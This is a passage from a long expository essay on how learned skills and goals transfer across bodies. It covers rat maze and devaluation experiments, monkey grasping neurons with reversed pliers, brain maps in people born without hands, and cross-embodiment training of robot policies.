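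### The cross-maze test

By the 1940s the argument was between two general theories of learning. Clark Hull held that each reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response, such as a junction and a right turn. Edward Tolman held that animals learn how the things around them are related and come to expect food in a particular place. Tolman later called this knowledge a *cognitive map*.

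Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish compared the two kinds of learning in 1946 in a plus-shaped maze. Rats started sometimes from one arm and sometimes from the opposite arm, with food in one of the two side arms. For one group the food was always in the same place, so the rats had to turn left from one start and right from the other. For the second group the food changed sides with the starting point, so the same turn always led to it. All eight rats in the place group learned within eight trials. None of the eight in the turn group learned as quickly, and five had not mastered the task after 72 trials. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, quotes the team's conclusion that a disposition to orient towards the goal is "simpler and more primitive" than one to turn right.

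This shows which task is easier, but not what a rat learns when either kind of learning would bring it to the food. To find that out, the experimenter trains the rat from one start only and then changes the start:

1. The rat always starts from the south arm and finds food in the east arm. It can succeed by going to the east arm or by turning right.
2. After some days, the experimenter starts it from the north arm.
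3. From there a right turn leads west, so a rat that repeats its old turn enters the west arm. A rat that goes to the old place has to turn left and enters the east arm.

Changing the rat's starting point tests whether it learned a place or a turn. As in the force-field experiments, what was learned could be described in terms of the room or in terms of the body. The rat's body stays the same, but from the new start the old movement no longer leads to the same place.

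Hugh Blodgett, a former student of Tolman's, and McCutchan published the first test of this kind in 1948. Their room looked the same in every direction except for a reflective disc 10 inches across, and for the test they moved the disc to the opposite side instead of moving the start. Most of the rats still made their old turn. Goodman points out that turning the other way would not clearly have shown place learning, because a rat could simply have learned to run towards the disc. Later experimenters therefore put many objects around the maze and left them where they were.

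Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place*, used the changed start to test the same rats at two stages of training. The rats ran four trials a day, always from the same start, and took the test on Days 8 and 16. Shortly before each test, the experimenters injected either salt water or lidocaine, a local anaesthetic that temporarily silences the tissue around it. They injected either the hippocampus, which is important for memory of places, or the caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum that is important for habits. The table shows which choice was more common in each group.

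| Injection | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | old place | old turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | no preference | old turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | old place | old place |

With an undisturbed brain, the rats went to the place early in training and repeated the turn after more training. They still remembered the place after they had learned the turn. On Day 16, rats with a silenced caudate nucleus went to where the food had been (last row of the table), although this memory would not otherwise have controlled their choice. By contrast, silencing the hippocampus on Day 8 removed the preference for the place but did not produce a preference for the turn, probably because the turning habit was still weak.

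*Place versus response learning revisited* reports a similar result without drugs. Rats trained on a radial maze, which has arms like the spokes of a wheel, under conditions that allowed both kinds of learning. The maze was then rearranged to test each kind separately, and well-trained rats did well on both tests. A rat can therefore remember a place and a turn at the same time, and a single test shows only which one controls its behaviour at that moment.

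Factors besides training also affect whether rats prefer the place or the turn. Goodman reviews experiments in which rats preferred the place in rooms with many visible landmarks and the turn in bare rooms. Stress, such as restraint or the smell of a predator, favours the turn. Longer gaps between trials do too. Rats learn a place faster with 30 seconds between trials than with 15 to 30 minutes, but they learn a turn faster with the longer gaps. Rats usually shift from place to turn, but those that swim to a hidden platform sometimes prefer the turn first and the place later, perhaps because swimming is stressful at first. Some researchers have found the usual shift only in male rats, with the females' choice depending on oestrogen, but others found no such dependence.

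Frank Restle concluded in 1957 that rats are by nature neither place learners nor turn learners, and that they use whatever relevant cues they have. A test of transfer may therefore give opposite results for the same animal and task, depending on when the test is run. A rat tested from a new start after one week may reach the food, but after two weeks, with more practice and fewer errors on the old route, the same rat may turn the wrong way.

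### Whether the animal still wants the food

We can't tell from the cross maze whether a rat goes to the east arm to get the food there or just out of habit. If it goes out of habit, the place would be a proxy for the food, as the end of the level was a proxy for the coin.

*Outcome devaluation* tests this by making the animal stop wanting the food. Adams and Dickinson used it in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Their rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and received another kind without having to do anything. The experimenters then used lithium chloride to make some rats ill after they had eaten the earned pellets, and others ill after they had eaten the other kind. Finally they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food, so the rats could not discover during the test that pressing now brought something unpleasant.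 They had to combine two things they already knew, that the lever had produced a certain pellet and that they no longer wanted that pellet.

The rats that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed less. Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* if it changes with the value of its outcome, and a *habit* if it continues regardless. In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Adams found that rats trained for 100 rewarded presses pressed less after devaluation, but rats trained for 500 kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.

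This definition of a goal is stricter than Shah and colleagues', because it requires the animal to act on what it expects the action to bring. It also partly answers Hadshar's objection that the coin agent might only be following a rule of thumb. A rule such as "press when the lever is there" contains nothing about the pellets, so making the pellets unpleasant would not change it.

Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018) combined devaluation with the cross-maze test in *The Response Strategy and the Place Strategy in a Plus-Maze Have Different Sensitivities to Devaluation of Expected Outcome*. They let some rats eat their fill of the food before starting them from the opposite arm. Hungry rats slightly favoured the old place, though not significantly, but most of the well-fed rats repeated the old turn. Thus only the place strategy depended on wanting the food, which is good evidence that place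 learners in such a maze are at least partly pursuing it.

### Attempts to produce habits by training

Long training does not always turn actions into habits. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) found that rats trained for a long time on two levers, each producing a different food, still pressed less for the food they no longer wanted. Having a choice between outcomes seems to keep behaviour goal-directed.

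The evidence from people is weaker still. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues tried to create habits by overtraining in five experiments and failed each time. People were about as good at withholding responses for outcomes that had lost their value after long training as after short training. Pool and colleagues (2022) then reported a larger, preregistered experiment run across four laboratories, which also found no overall effect of the amount of training.

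Defenders of the idea reply that an average can hide the effect. In an exploratory analysis, Pool and colleagues found that people with little stress became more habitual with training, whereas those with a lot of stress were already habitual after moderate training. This pattern fits the effect of stress on rats in the cross maze, but the team looked for it only after the main result was negative, so the pattern needs a new test.

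Another reply is that people do form habits but usually have time to override them. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-Dependent Competition Between Goal-Directed and Habitual Response Preparation*, had people practise pressing a particular key for each of several symbols, then changed the correct keys for some of the symbols. People pressed the new key when they had enough time, but often pressed the old one when they had to answer within a fraction of a second, especially after long practice. This seems the better of the two replies, since it explains why ordinary devaluation tests, which give people time to think, find so little evidence of habits. It also means that a learner can perform correctly after a change and still have the old response ready, which an unhurried test would not reveal.

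## Monkeys using reversed pliers and people born without hands

In the cross maze, a new starting point made the old turn lead to the wrong arm. Reversed pliers similarly make a monkey's usual grasping movement produce the wrong result. Ordinary pliers close when the hand closes, but reversed pliers close when the hand opens, so the monkey has to make the opposite movement to pick up the same piece of food. Neuroscientists can record from the monkey's brain during the task to look directly for the different levels of control, which the early maze researchers could only infer from the rats' behaviour.

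### Neurons that fire for grasping

Most of this research concerns two areas of the macaque brain. F1 is the primary motor cortex, which sends many of the brain's commands to the spinal cord. F5 lies further forward, in the ventral (lower) premotor cortex, and helps choose a grip that suits the object. *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* (Colbourne, Auersperg and colleagues, 2021) reports that monkeys shape their hands wrongly and make grasping errors when experimenters inactivate F5 or the parietal area that supplies it with information about the object.

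In the 1980s Giacomo Rizzolatti's group at the University of Parma found that many F5 neurons fire for a type of act instead of a particular movement. Rizzolatti and Gentilucci write in *Motor and Visual-Motor Functions of the Premotor Cortex* that the same neuron may fire when the monkey grasps with the right hand, the left hand and often the mouth. The review *Grasping actions and social interaction* adds that an F5 neuron that fires when the fingers move to take hold of an object typically does not fire during similar finger movements made for another purpose, such as scratching.

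"Goal" has a narrow meaning in this literature. The same review distinguishes the overarching goal of an action, such as eating an apple, from the goals of the motor acts that lead to it, which are reaching for the apple, grasping it, bringing it to the mouth and biting. Researchers usually attribute the second kind of goal to F5 neurons. If an F5 neuron fires equally whether a monkey grasps an apple to eat it or to throw it away, its firing reflects the grasp, not the monkey's reason for grasping.

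Many F5 neurons also depend on the type of grasp. Some fire for a precision grip between finger and thumb, and others for a whole-hand grip. A precision grip needs digits that can meet at their tips, so these neurons are less independent of the body than those that fire for both hand and mouth. Even a neuron that fires for both might only encode a closing movement, since the hand and mouth both close around what they grasp.

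### Hand and tool moving in opposite directions

In *When Pliers Become Fingers in the Monkey Motor System* (2008), Umiltà and colleagues used the two kinds of pliers to separate grasping from closing the hand. They trained macaques to pick things up with each tool and recorded neurons in F5 and F1 that were active when the animals grasped with the bare hand.

| Tool and stage | Hand | Tips of the pliers |
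|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pliers, approaching the food | opens | open |
| Ordinary pliers, taking the food | closes | close |
| Reversed pliers, approaching the food | closes | open |
| Reversed pliers, taking the food | opens | close |

With ordinary pliers, a neuron tied to closing the hand and a neuron tied to taking the food fire at the same moment. With reversed pliers, the first fires during the approach and the second fires when the tips close on the food.

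The activity of the F5 neurons matched the movement of the pliers' tips. A neuron that fired as the fingers closed on food also fired as the tips closed, whether the hand was closing or opening at the time. Some F1 neurons behaved the same way, while the activity of others matched the movement of the fingers.

Umiltà and colleagues conclude that both areas are organised around goals. Their evidence supports this better for F5 than for F1, where some neurons still followed the hand's movement. Other F1 neurons did follow the tool, which is striking because F1 is the cortical area most closely connected to the muscles. Earlier experiments had shown that some F1 neurons follow the direction of a wrist movement in space, whichever muscles produce it.

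If an F5 neuron fires in the same way while the hand does the opposite, something between that neuron and the hand muscles must have changed. The brain must translate "close the tips" into "open the fingers", and the F1 neurons whose firing followed the fingers may be part of that translation. This resembles Raibert's separation between a path and the commands for a particular limb, except that here the limb stayed the same and the tool changed what its movements did.

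### A visible effect or a purpose

The experiment with reversed pliers rules out that these F5 neurons follow the hand's movement. They might follow whether the monkey gets the food. But the monkey could also see the tips of the tool close whenever it took the food, so the neurons might instead follow a proxy for getting it, the visible closing of whatever is at the end of the arm.

A different tool could show whether a neuron tracks taking possession of an object or the closing of the tool's tips. Some pliers pick up a ring by spreading their tips inside it. The neuron should fire as these tips spread if it tracks taking possession, but not if it tracks closing.

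In 2010, Rochat and colleagues recorded F5 *mirror neurons*, which fire both when a monkey performs an act and when it sees another individual perform it. Nearly all the neurons that responded to the sight of a hand grasping also responded to pliers grasping, and many responded when the experimenter speared food with a stick. A stick does not close on the food it spears, so closing cannot fully explain these responses. But the neurons fired earliest and most strongly for the hand, which suggests that the familiar body part still mattered. The monkeys were watching someone else act, so the result may not hold for the neurons' activity when the monkey itself acts.

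*Selectivity for grip type and action goal* describes a second experiment, which kept the grasp the same but varied its purpose. Researchers recorded 173 grasping neurons, 87 in F5 and 86 in the parietal area PFG, while monkeys grasped things either to eat them or to place them somewhere. Most neurons in both areas fired differently for different grips. Many, particularly in PFG, also fired differently depending on what the monkey was going to do next. Control experiments indicated that the effect of the next action came more from the goal than from particular features of the setting. Information about the grip appeared first, followed by information about the purpose, probably to prepare the next act.

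Brain activity therefore carries information about purpose as well as the grasp. However, the team varied the purpose without changing the tool, and Umiltà and colleagues did the reverse. An experiment would have to vary both to test whether the same neurons distinguish eating from placing with either kind of pliers, just as the last row of the two-joint arm's table combined a new arm with a new cup position.

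The monkeys' training also limits the inference, because they had to learn to use the reversed pliers before anyone could record the results. During practice, they repeatedly opened their hands as the tips caught food. F5 neurons that already fired when food was caught could have become linked to the new hand movement through this repetition. Their activity would then look like an abstract goal that controls any tool, even though the monkey had learned a separate connection for each one. Recordings from a monkey's first attempts with the reversed pliers would help decide between these explanations. If F5 activity already followed the tips while the monkey was still moving its hand the wrong way, the goal signal would have come before the new skill.

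A tool can also make a problem harder even when the goal stays the same. Colbourne and colleagues describe two studies in which bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans had to move food through an upright maze while avoiding traps. Some could use their fingers, while others had to use a stick. Among apes new to such tasks, only a few of those using a stick learned to avoid the traps, in contrast to those using their fingers. An ape using a stick has to divide its attention between the stick, the food and the traps, and it can no longer feel the surfaces with its fingertips. The apes had to learn the same thing about the traps in both versions, but using a stick instead of fingers interfered with learning it.

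Practice with a tool also affects how the brain treats the space around the hand. Some neurons in a macaque's parietal cortex respond to things near the hand, and Colbourne and colleagues report that during tool use, the area in which they respond to things expands to include the space around the tool. The expansion ends shortly after the tool stops being useful, even if the monkey is still holding it, so it depends on what the monkey is doing with the tool.

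### Watching hands without having them

Nearly all human volunteers, like the monkeys that used pliers, have used their hands since infancy. This complicates the experiments, because activity in a "grasping area" while someone grasps with a foot might come from imagining the same act with a hand.

Betti and colleagues conclude that watching someone grasp an object activates the observer's hand, the usual means of grasping, even if the person uses another body part. They showed volunteers clips of a woman picking up an upright stick with her hand, foot, mouth, elbow or knee. Just before she touched it, a magnetic pulse over the hand area of the volunteer's motor cortex made the hand muscles twitch. A larger twitch means the muscle is more ready to act. In the 25 volunteers whose data the team analysed, the muscle that moves the index finger responded more than the one that moves the little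 finger when the woman used her hand, foot or elbow.

People born without hands have no history of using them. In *Aplasics Born without Hands Mirror the Goal of Hand Actions with Their Feet*, Gazzola, van der Worp and colleagues (2007) scanned two people born without arms or hands while they watched hand actions. Both also performed actions with their feet and mouths so that the researchers could locate the brain areas controlling those parts. Watching hand actions activated areas that controlled their feet. Gazzola and colleagues inferred that the brain matches an observed action to whatever movement the observer's own body would use to achieve the same goal.

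That is a reasonable reading, though it rests on only two people. Both had also spent their lives seeing other people's hands do what their own feet did, such as lifting a cup. They could have learned to link each hand action to a foot movement one by one, much as the monkeys may have learned each tool. And because the task was only to watch, it shows which movements an observer associates with a hand action, but not that the observer could transfer a skill from one limb to another.

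People can recognise actions that their own body could never perform, but they seem to draw on their body's experience when the visual information is poor. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, tested people born without upper limbs with animations in which only points of light show the moving body. The participants recognised arm actions as well as leg actions when the animations were intact, but were less accurate with arm actions when the researchers degraded the images.

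### Maps of toes and of missing hands

In brain areas more closely connected to the skin and muscles, organisation depends much more on the body. The primary somatosensory cortex, which receives touch signals, contains a detailed map of each hand in which neighbouring fingers have neighbouring and partly overlapping areas. People do not normally have a map like this for their toes, although some monkeys do.

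Dempsey-Jones, Wesselink and colleagues (2019), in *Organized Toe Maps in Extreme Foot Users*, found toe maps in the brains of two professional artists who were born without arms and paint with their feet. Each artist uses one foot for skilled work and the other to steady things. The researchers touched the toes one at a time during a high-resolution brain scan. Both artists had distinct brain areas for four of the five toes of the skilled foot, in the order expected of a hand. The maps of nine people with two hands showed no such order.

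The team then measured how much the brain's responses differed between the toes in each pair, and compared the pattern of these differences with the pattern for fingers in typical hands. A correlation of 1 would mean the toes differed from one another in the same pattern as fingers do.

| Area of the brain | Artist 1 | Artist 2 | Average of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot area | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
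| Hand area | 0.58 | 0.52 | −0.09 |

Five toes make only ten pairs, so each correlation rests on ten numbers, but the gap between artists and controls is large. The artists were also better than controls at judging which of two toes the experimenter had touched first. Surprisingly, they were no better at moving one toe while keeping the others still. Their feet may differ from those of controls in coordinated use, such as holding a brush, and in having spent most of their lives out of closed shoes. Dempsey-Jones and colleagues suggest that people are born with the capacity for toe maps, and that the maps either never develop or fade in those who use their feet only for walking.

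The toe maps show that an area near the bottom of the hierarchy changes according to the work a limb does. They don't show that a skill passed from hands to feet, because the artists never had hands. Amputees have lived both with and without the missing hand, and their brains retain much of its representation. *Obtaining and maintaining cortical hand representation* (Wesselink, van den Heiligenberg and colleagues, 2019) compared 18 people who had lost a hand or arm with 13 people born with one hand. Each participant tried to move individual fingers of the missing hand during a scan. The amputees had lived without the hand for 18 years on average, but their pattern of activity had a correlation of 0.75 with that of a typical hand. This did not differ significantly from the result for people with two hands. In people born with one hand, the correlation was 0.29.

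Amputees who felt more phantom fingers move had more typical maps, but the map does not depend entirely on phantom sensations, since three amputees with hardly any still averaged 0.83. A representation of fingers had survived for years with no fingers left to move, so surviving a change of body does not by itself make a representation useful for the new body.

The brain area for the missing hand can become active when other limbs move. Makin, Cramer and colleagues (2013), in *Deprivation-related and use-dependent plasticity go hand in hand*, found that people born with one hand used the shorter arm more in daily life than amputees did, while amputees relied more on the intact hand. Scans showed a matching difference in the missing hand's area, which responded strongly when people born with one hand moved the shorter arm and when amputees moved the intact hand.

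*Plasticity based on compensatory effector use* (Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2018) found that in people born without hands who use their feet for everything, the primary hand area responded more to body parts next to the hand in the brain's map than to the feet, even though the participants did not use those parts as hands. Dempsey-Jones and colleagues also found no more toe activity in the artists' hand area than in controls, although the activity there had a hand-like pattern. Practice evidently cannot assign an area of primary cortex to just any limb. The arm may have an advantage because it is next to the hand on the map, while the foot is far away.

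The extra activity is of doubtful use. *Does Ipsilateral Remapping Following Hand Loss Impact Motor Control of the Intact Hand?* reports that amputees' intact hands performed no better outside the scanner and, if anything, worse inside it. The activity could be a copy of the commands to the intact hand. People with two hands need such a copy to coordinate them, but amputees do not.

### From body parts to types of action

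Striem-Amit and colleagues found a different pattern in the association cortex, which combines information from several senses and from movement. A parietal region there typically responds most strongly to hand movements, but in people born without hands it responded most strongly to foot movements. The region seems to support skilled action by whichever limb a person uses for it.

*Evidence for an effector-independent action system from people born without hands* (Liu, Vannuscorps and colleagues, 2020) tested whether activity in each brain area depended more on the limb used or on the type of action, reaching or grasping. Four people born without hands or arms reached for and grasped objects with their feet during a brain scan. The control group did the tasks with their hands and then with their toes, according to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Study of Reaching and Grasping with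 Hand or Foot Reveals Novel Brain Insights*.

The primary areas responded more strongly to hand actions in controls and to foot actions in people without hands. In both groups, parts of the left parietal and dorsal premotor cortex, the basal ganglia and the cerebellum responded differently to reaching and grasping, whichever limb was used. Within the left dorsal premotor cortex, selectivity shifted gradually from the body part in areas nearest the primary motor cortex to the type of action in areas further forward.

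The body's influence therefore fades with distance from the primary cortex rather than ending at a sharp line between two areas. The representation of a type of act, such as grasping, becomes independent of the body. A type of act is more abstract than the commands to muscles but less abstract than the purpose of the action. Nobody in this experiment had to grasp the same object for two different reasons, so the areas that distinguished grasping from reaching may contain no information about why a person grasps.

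Grasping also demands more precision than simple reaching, whether with a hand or a foot, so an area that responds to precision would distinguish grasping from reaching in both groups. Each small volume in a brain scan contains a very large number of neurons, so the same part of the parietal cortex could hold separate groups of neurons for hands and feet, side by side. Single-neuron recordings like those from F5 avoid this second problem, but they come from a few trained monkeys.

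Human premotor cortex sometimes looks less independent of the body than F5. Betti and colleagues describe a study by Jastorff and colleagues in which people watched a foot, a hand or a mouth drag, drop, grasp and push things. Activity clustered by body part in the premotor cortex and by type of act in the inferior parietal lobule. The results may differ from those in monkeys because of the species, the method or the part of the premotor cortex studied, since the region is large and has a gradient of its own.

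Reaching and grasping are very old abilities, so evolution might have given them their own brain areas that work for any limb. Tool use is much more recent. Technology Networks' *How People Born Without Hands Reveal Brain Flexibility* describes a study published in August 2025, in which Striem-Amit and her colleagues found that brain areas involved in using tools by hand were also active when people born without hands used tools with their feet. This makes it less likely that only a few inherited actions are independent of the limb that performs them. But these people had used tools with their feet since childhood, so the result shows where the brain puts a skill that a different body has learned from the start. It doesn't show how much of that skill a person could use with an unfamiliar limb.

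## Training one robot policy on data from many robots

Most policies trained on data from many robots learn by imitating demonstrations recorded on those robots. Roboticists choose which robots' recordings to include, so they can leave one robot out, retrain the policy and compare the results to see what depended on that robot's data. Experimenters cannot do the same with people born without hands, because they cannot take away part of the practice these people have had with their feet since childhood.

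### Fitting the recordings together

Robots differ in their sensors and the commands they accept. An arm may have six joints or seven, a two-armed robot may need 14 joint positions at every step, and a robot on wheels needs little more than a direction and a distance. Engineers have three main ways to combine recordings from such different robots into one training set.

One way to train a single policy on many robots is to describe every action by what the robot's hand, or end effector, does. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) used seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for how far the gripper is open. Software on each robot turns these numbers into joint movements. According to the project page, the team set any number a robot did not use to zero during training, which engineers call padding.

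The common format is only partly standardized. O'Neill and colleagues rescaled each laboratory's numbers but kept its coordinate axes, and the numbers could stand for positions or speeds. The same seven numbers can therefore produce very different motions on two robots, so the policy has to infer from the camera image which motion will result.

Another way is to give each type of robot its own output layer. *Scaling Cross-Embodied Learning* (Doshi, Walke and colleagues, 2024) does this with CrossFormer, a network of 130 million parameters trained on 900,000 recordings from 20 kinds of robot. All robots share the middle of the network, which processes camera images, joint readings and the instruction. One of four output layers, or heads, then produces 7 numbers for a single arm, 2 for a navigating robot, 14 for a pair of arms or 12 for the legs of a quadruped. Nobody has to decide which leg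 movement corresponds to which hand movement, but nothing in the design makes the network treat similar actions by an arm and a quadruped as similar.

The third way, common in navigation, is to have the policy output waypoints, which are points a short distance ahead of the robot.

A policy's output format limits what can carry over to another robot. If a policy that outputs hand positions helps a second arm, what carries over must be the hand's path or something more abstract.

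### Open X-Embodiment and the RT-X models

Twenty-one institutions combined 60 existing datasets into Open X-Embodiment, which contains more than a million recordings from 22 robots. The first experiments used only nine of these robots, all of them arms, because the dataset kept growing after the training. O'Neill and colleagues trained two existing models on the pooled data: RT-1, a robot network with 35 million parameters, and RT-2, a VLA with up to 55 billion. They named the new versions RT-1-X and RT-2-X, and ran 3,600 trials on six robots.

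RT-1-X did well on robots that had little data of their own. On four of five small datasets, it beat the method that the dataset's own laboratory had developed, and its average success rate was 1.5 times as high. It also beat an RT-1 trained only on the laboratory's own data, by about the same margin on average. The two networks have the same design, so this gain must come from the other robots' recordings.

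The results were different for two robots with large datasets, the WidowX, a low-cost arm tested in two places, and Google's own robot.

| Robot and place | Original method | RT-1, this robot's data only | RT-1-X | RT-2-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX, Stanford | 13% | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX, Berkeley | 13% | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google robot | not tested | 92% | 73% | 91% |

RT-1 did worse on all three tests after training on the pooled data, most clearly on the Google robot. This is called negative transfer. O'Neill and colleagues think the network was too small to learn from so much varied data, and RT-2-X, which has more than a thousand times as many parameters, avoided the loss. Because RT-2-X is so much larger and had also learned from images and text on the web, its lead over RT-1 at Stanford doesn't show that the other robots' recordings helped.

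A second experiment provides better evidence. The team gave the Google robot tasks with objects and skills that appeared in the WidowX recordings but not in its own. RT-2, trained on the Google robot's data alone, succeeded in 27.3% of trials. RT-2-X, a model of the same size trained on other robots' data as well, succeeded in 75.8%. When the team removed the WidowX recordings and trained again, success fell to 42.8%, so about two thirds of the gain depended on those recordings. Pretraining on web data also mattered, since a smaller version with 5 billion parameters succeeded in 44.4% of trials with it and 0% without it.

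The Google robot can't have copied the WidowX's joint movements, and it is unlikely to have copied exact hand paths, because the two robots' coordinate axes were not aligned. The project page describes the new skills as a better understanding of spatial relations, and reports that changing a preposition in the instruction could change what the robot did. This suggests that RT-2-X learned what instructions mean from one robot's data and carried them out using the other robot's own movements.

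It may also have learned something simpler, such as what the objects in the WidowX recordings look like. A general improvement in vision is less likely, because RT-2 and RT-2-X scored almost the same (62% and 61%) on a separate test with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms.

CrossFormer's results were more modest. It succeeded 73% of the time on average across all the robots tested, against 67% for networks of the same design each trained on data from a single robot. Doshi and colleagues write that their results do not yet show significant positive transfer. Training one network for arms, wheels and legs did at least avoid negative transfer.

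### Why navigation transfers more easily

Navigation policies leave the motor commands to a controller on each robot. In *NavVerse* (2026), a simulated test of indoor and outdoor navigation, the controller compares the robot's position with a point on the path 0.3 metres ahead and calculates how fast the robot should move forwards, move sideways and turn. It repeats this 50 times a second and counts a waypoint as reached when the robot is within 3 centimetres and 3 degrees of it.

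Speed still differs between robots, since a waypoint that suits a fast vehicle may be too far ahead for a slow one. *Embodiment-Agnostic Navigation Policy Trained with Visual Demonstrations* (2024) handles this by rescaling each recorded position p:

p̄ = (p − β_min) / (β_max − β_min)

Here β_min and β_max correspond to the slowest and fastest motion in the dataset. When the policy runs on a robot, the software multiplies the policy's output by a factor based on that robot's top speed, so a robot with twice the top speed gets waypoints twice as far away. Experiments with *GNM* (2022), an earlier navigation model, suggest that such rescaling helps policies learn and work on new robots.

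Doshi and colleagues used CrossFormer's waypoint head to fly a quadcopter, although the training data contained no quadcopters. They kept the aircraft at a fixed height, so controlling it was like controlling any other robot that moves in two dimensions. They tested it only three times, each in a different place.

The controller compensates for differences in motors and limbs but not in sensors. In *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation*, Yang, Glossop and colleagues (2024) flew the same kind of quadcopter with a different policy. Because its camera had a different lens, the quadcopter did much worse where nothing clearly marked the corners, so they had to test it among bright objects that showed where to turn.

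Yang and colleagues note that navigation policies work on new robots without further training, whereas arms still need recordings from the particular arm and its control scheme. They collected 400 such recordings for their own arms. An arm has a controller too, but the policy must still account for how the gripper's shape affects its grasp. Even their quadruped received only a heading, not commands for its legs, and they point out that a hand with several fingers has no equally simple description. CrossFormer commanded a quadruped's 12 leg joints, but it had trained on 25 minutes of walking by that model of robot.

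Yang and colleagues also looked for something that navigation and grasping share. When an arm with a camera on its wrist moves down towards an object, its camera view changes much as a wheeled robot's does when it drives forwards. They therefore treated the wheeled robot's "forwards" as the arm's "down" and trained one policy on both, giving it an image of the finished task as its goal. Adding navigation data raised the arm's success by an average of 20% over five tasks.

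One of these tasks was to pick the right object out of five unfamiliar ones. The arm succeeded in 55% of trials when its policy was trained with navigation data and 20% without. The team then trained policies without goal images and counted grasping any object as a success. The arm succeeded in 45% of these trials with navigation data and 40% without. So navigation data seems to have taught the policy to compare the current view with the goal, but hardly anything about grasping. With only 20 trials per condition, this evidence is suggestive at best. Data from arms improved navigation by 5 to 7%, which the team accepts could be due to chance.

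### Variety for new views, pairing for new bodies

Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, asked which recordings from other robots are worth collecting. They took π0.5, a VLA pretrained on large amounts of robot data, and trained it further on 50 demonstrations from the target robot together with a fixed number from other robots. The target robot's demonstrations did not show the exact task or scene used in the test.

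They chose the other robots' demonstrations either to be as diverse as possible or to fill gaps in the target robot's data. They also varied whether the demonstrations were unrelated to the target's, matched by task, or matched by trajectory. In demonstrations matched by task, both robots do the same thing with the same objects in the same layout, and in those matched by trajectory, their hands also follow similar paths past the objects. They matched paths using *dynamic time warping*, which stretches or compresses the timing of one recording until its stages line up with another's. They call the matched demonstrations *data analogies*.

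When the change was visual, more camera positions, lighting conditions and backgrounds raised success by 17% on average. A wider range of robots helped little when the change was to the body, raising success only from 42% to 44%. In that case, paired demonstrations outperformed unpaired ones by an average of 23 percentage points. Once the demonstrations were matched by trajectory, choosing them to suit the target robot's body produced about the same success rate (62%) as choosing them for variety (64%).

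On real arms, replacing part of a large unpaired collection with paired demonstrations improved success by an average of 22.5% according to the paper's abstract, or 25% according to its detailed results. The team also tried to transfer two tasks from the WidowX recordings to other arms. The new arms failed every time with those recordings alone, but after the team added paired demonstrations, they put a strawberry in a pot in up to 75% of trials and stacked blocks in up to 65%. Pairing also seems to help when the demonstrator is human, since *BATCH* (2026) reports better results on two real tasks after aligning human and robot demonstrations in time.

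The policy in these experiments outputs joint commands, so it can't rely on a shared format for hand positions. Paired demonstrations show it which joint movements of one arm correspond to those of another. In effect, the researchers solve the correspondence problem themselves and include the solution in the training data. Both kinds of pairing keep the goal the same, but matching the trajectory worked better than matching the task alone, so the path of the hand seems to provide useful information beyond the goal.

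### Traces of the hand's path

Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, tested the importance of the path more directly. They trained a VLA to predict extra information along with its actions, choosing information that should look similar whichever robot does the task. They compared three kinds:

- boxes around the objects that the robot should handle
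- short descriptions of the next movement, such as "move left and down"
- traces of the end effector's future path, drawn as points on the camera image

The researchers first trained on three simulated arms, then added 50 demonstrations per task from a new arm and tested it in simulated kitchens. All three kinds of information helped, traces the most and boxes the least. Combining all three worked better than using any one alone for two of the three target robots. The third, an arm with a gripper unlike any in the earlier data, did best with traces alone.

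In three of the four tasks, the benefit of the extra predictions grew with the amount of data from other robots. They raised success by 5% when the policy had only the new arm's demonstrations, by 15% with 900 demonstrations per task from other arms, and by 19% with 3,000. The fourth task, turning on a tap, showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because taps vary so little that the new arm's demonstrations were nearly enough. The policy did not have to produce the traces during the test, so learning to predict them must have changed how it processed the images.

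In another comparison, the team removed the actions from the other robots' recordings and kept only the boxes and traces. Policies trained this way did 11% better than policies that had the actions but no boxes or traces. Part of the advantage may come from the new arm's demonstrations, which had boxes and traces only in the first case. Still, the result suggests that a policy can gain more from seeing where another robot's hand went than from the commands that moved it. Training without the other robots' actions did not work for the arm with the unfamiliar gripper.

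On two real arms, pretraining in simulation with all three kinds of information improved task progress by 28% over the same pretraining without them. This figure measures their combined effect, not the effect of the traces alone. Pretraining in simulation without the extra information improved progress by only 7% over training on the real arms' demonstrations alone.

These results favour the middle of the three levels, the path in task space, over commands to joints. They are weaker evidence about goals, because a trace that ends at a mug shows where the mug is as well as how to get there, and every policy also received a written instruction. Sridhar and colleagues add that their simulated robots shared a controller, tasks, scenes and range of camera positions, which made the traces more alike than they would be in ordinary robot datasets.

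### A test of 812 pairs of robots

A July 2026 preprint, *Neither Morphological Similarity nor Data Diversity Governs Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies*, is the strongest evidence against most roboticists' expectation that similar robots learn more from each other. It compares 29 simulated robots: 14 arms, 7 quadrupeds and 8 humanoids or other two-legged robots. Each robot served as the source for each of the others, giving 812 ordered pairs.

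Every policy has three parts. An encoder specific to the robot processes its observations, a core of the same design for all robots does most of the work, and an output layer specific to the robot produces its actions. For each pair, the experiment went as follows:

1. The policy learned on the source robot.
2. Its core moved to the target robot and stayed frozen, so later training could not change it.
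3. The target's encoder and output layer learned from 30 demonstrations on the target.
4. A second policy of the same design learned from the same 30 demonstrations with no source.
5. Both policies attempted the task in 50 test episodes.

The measure of transfer is then

transfer gain = success with the source's core − success from scratch

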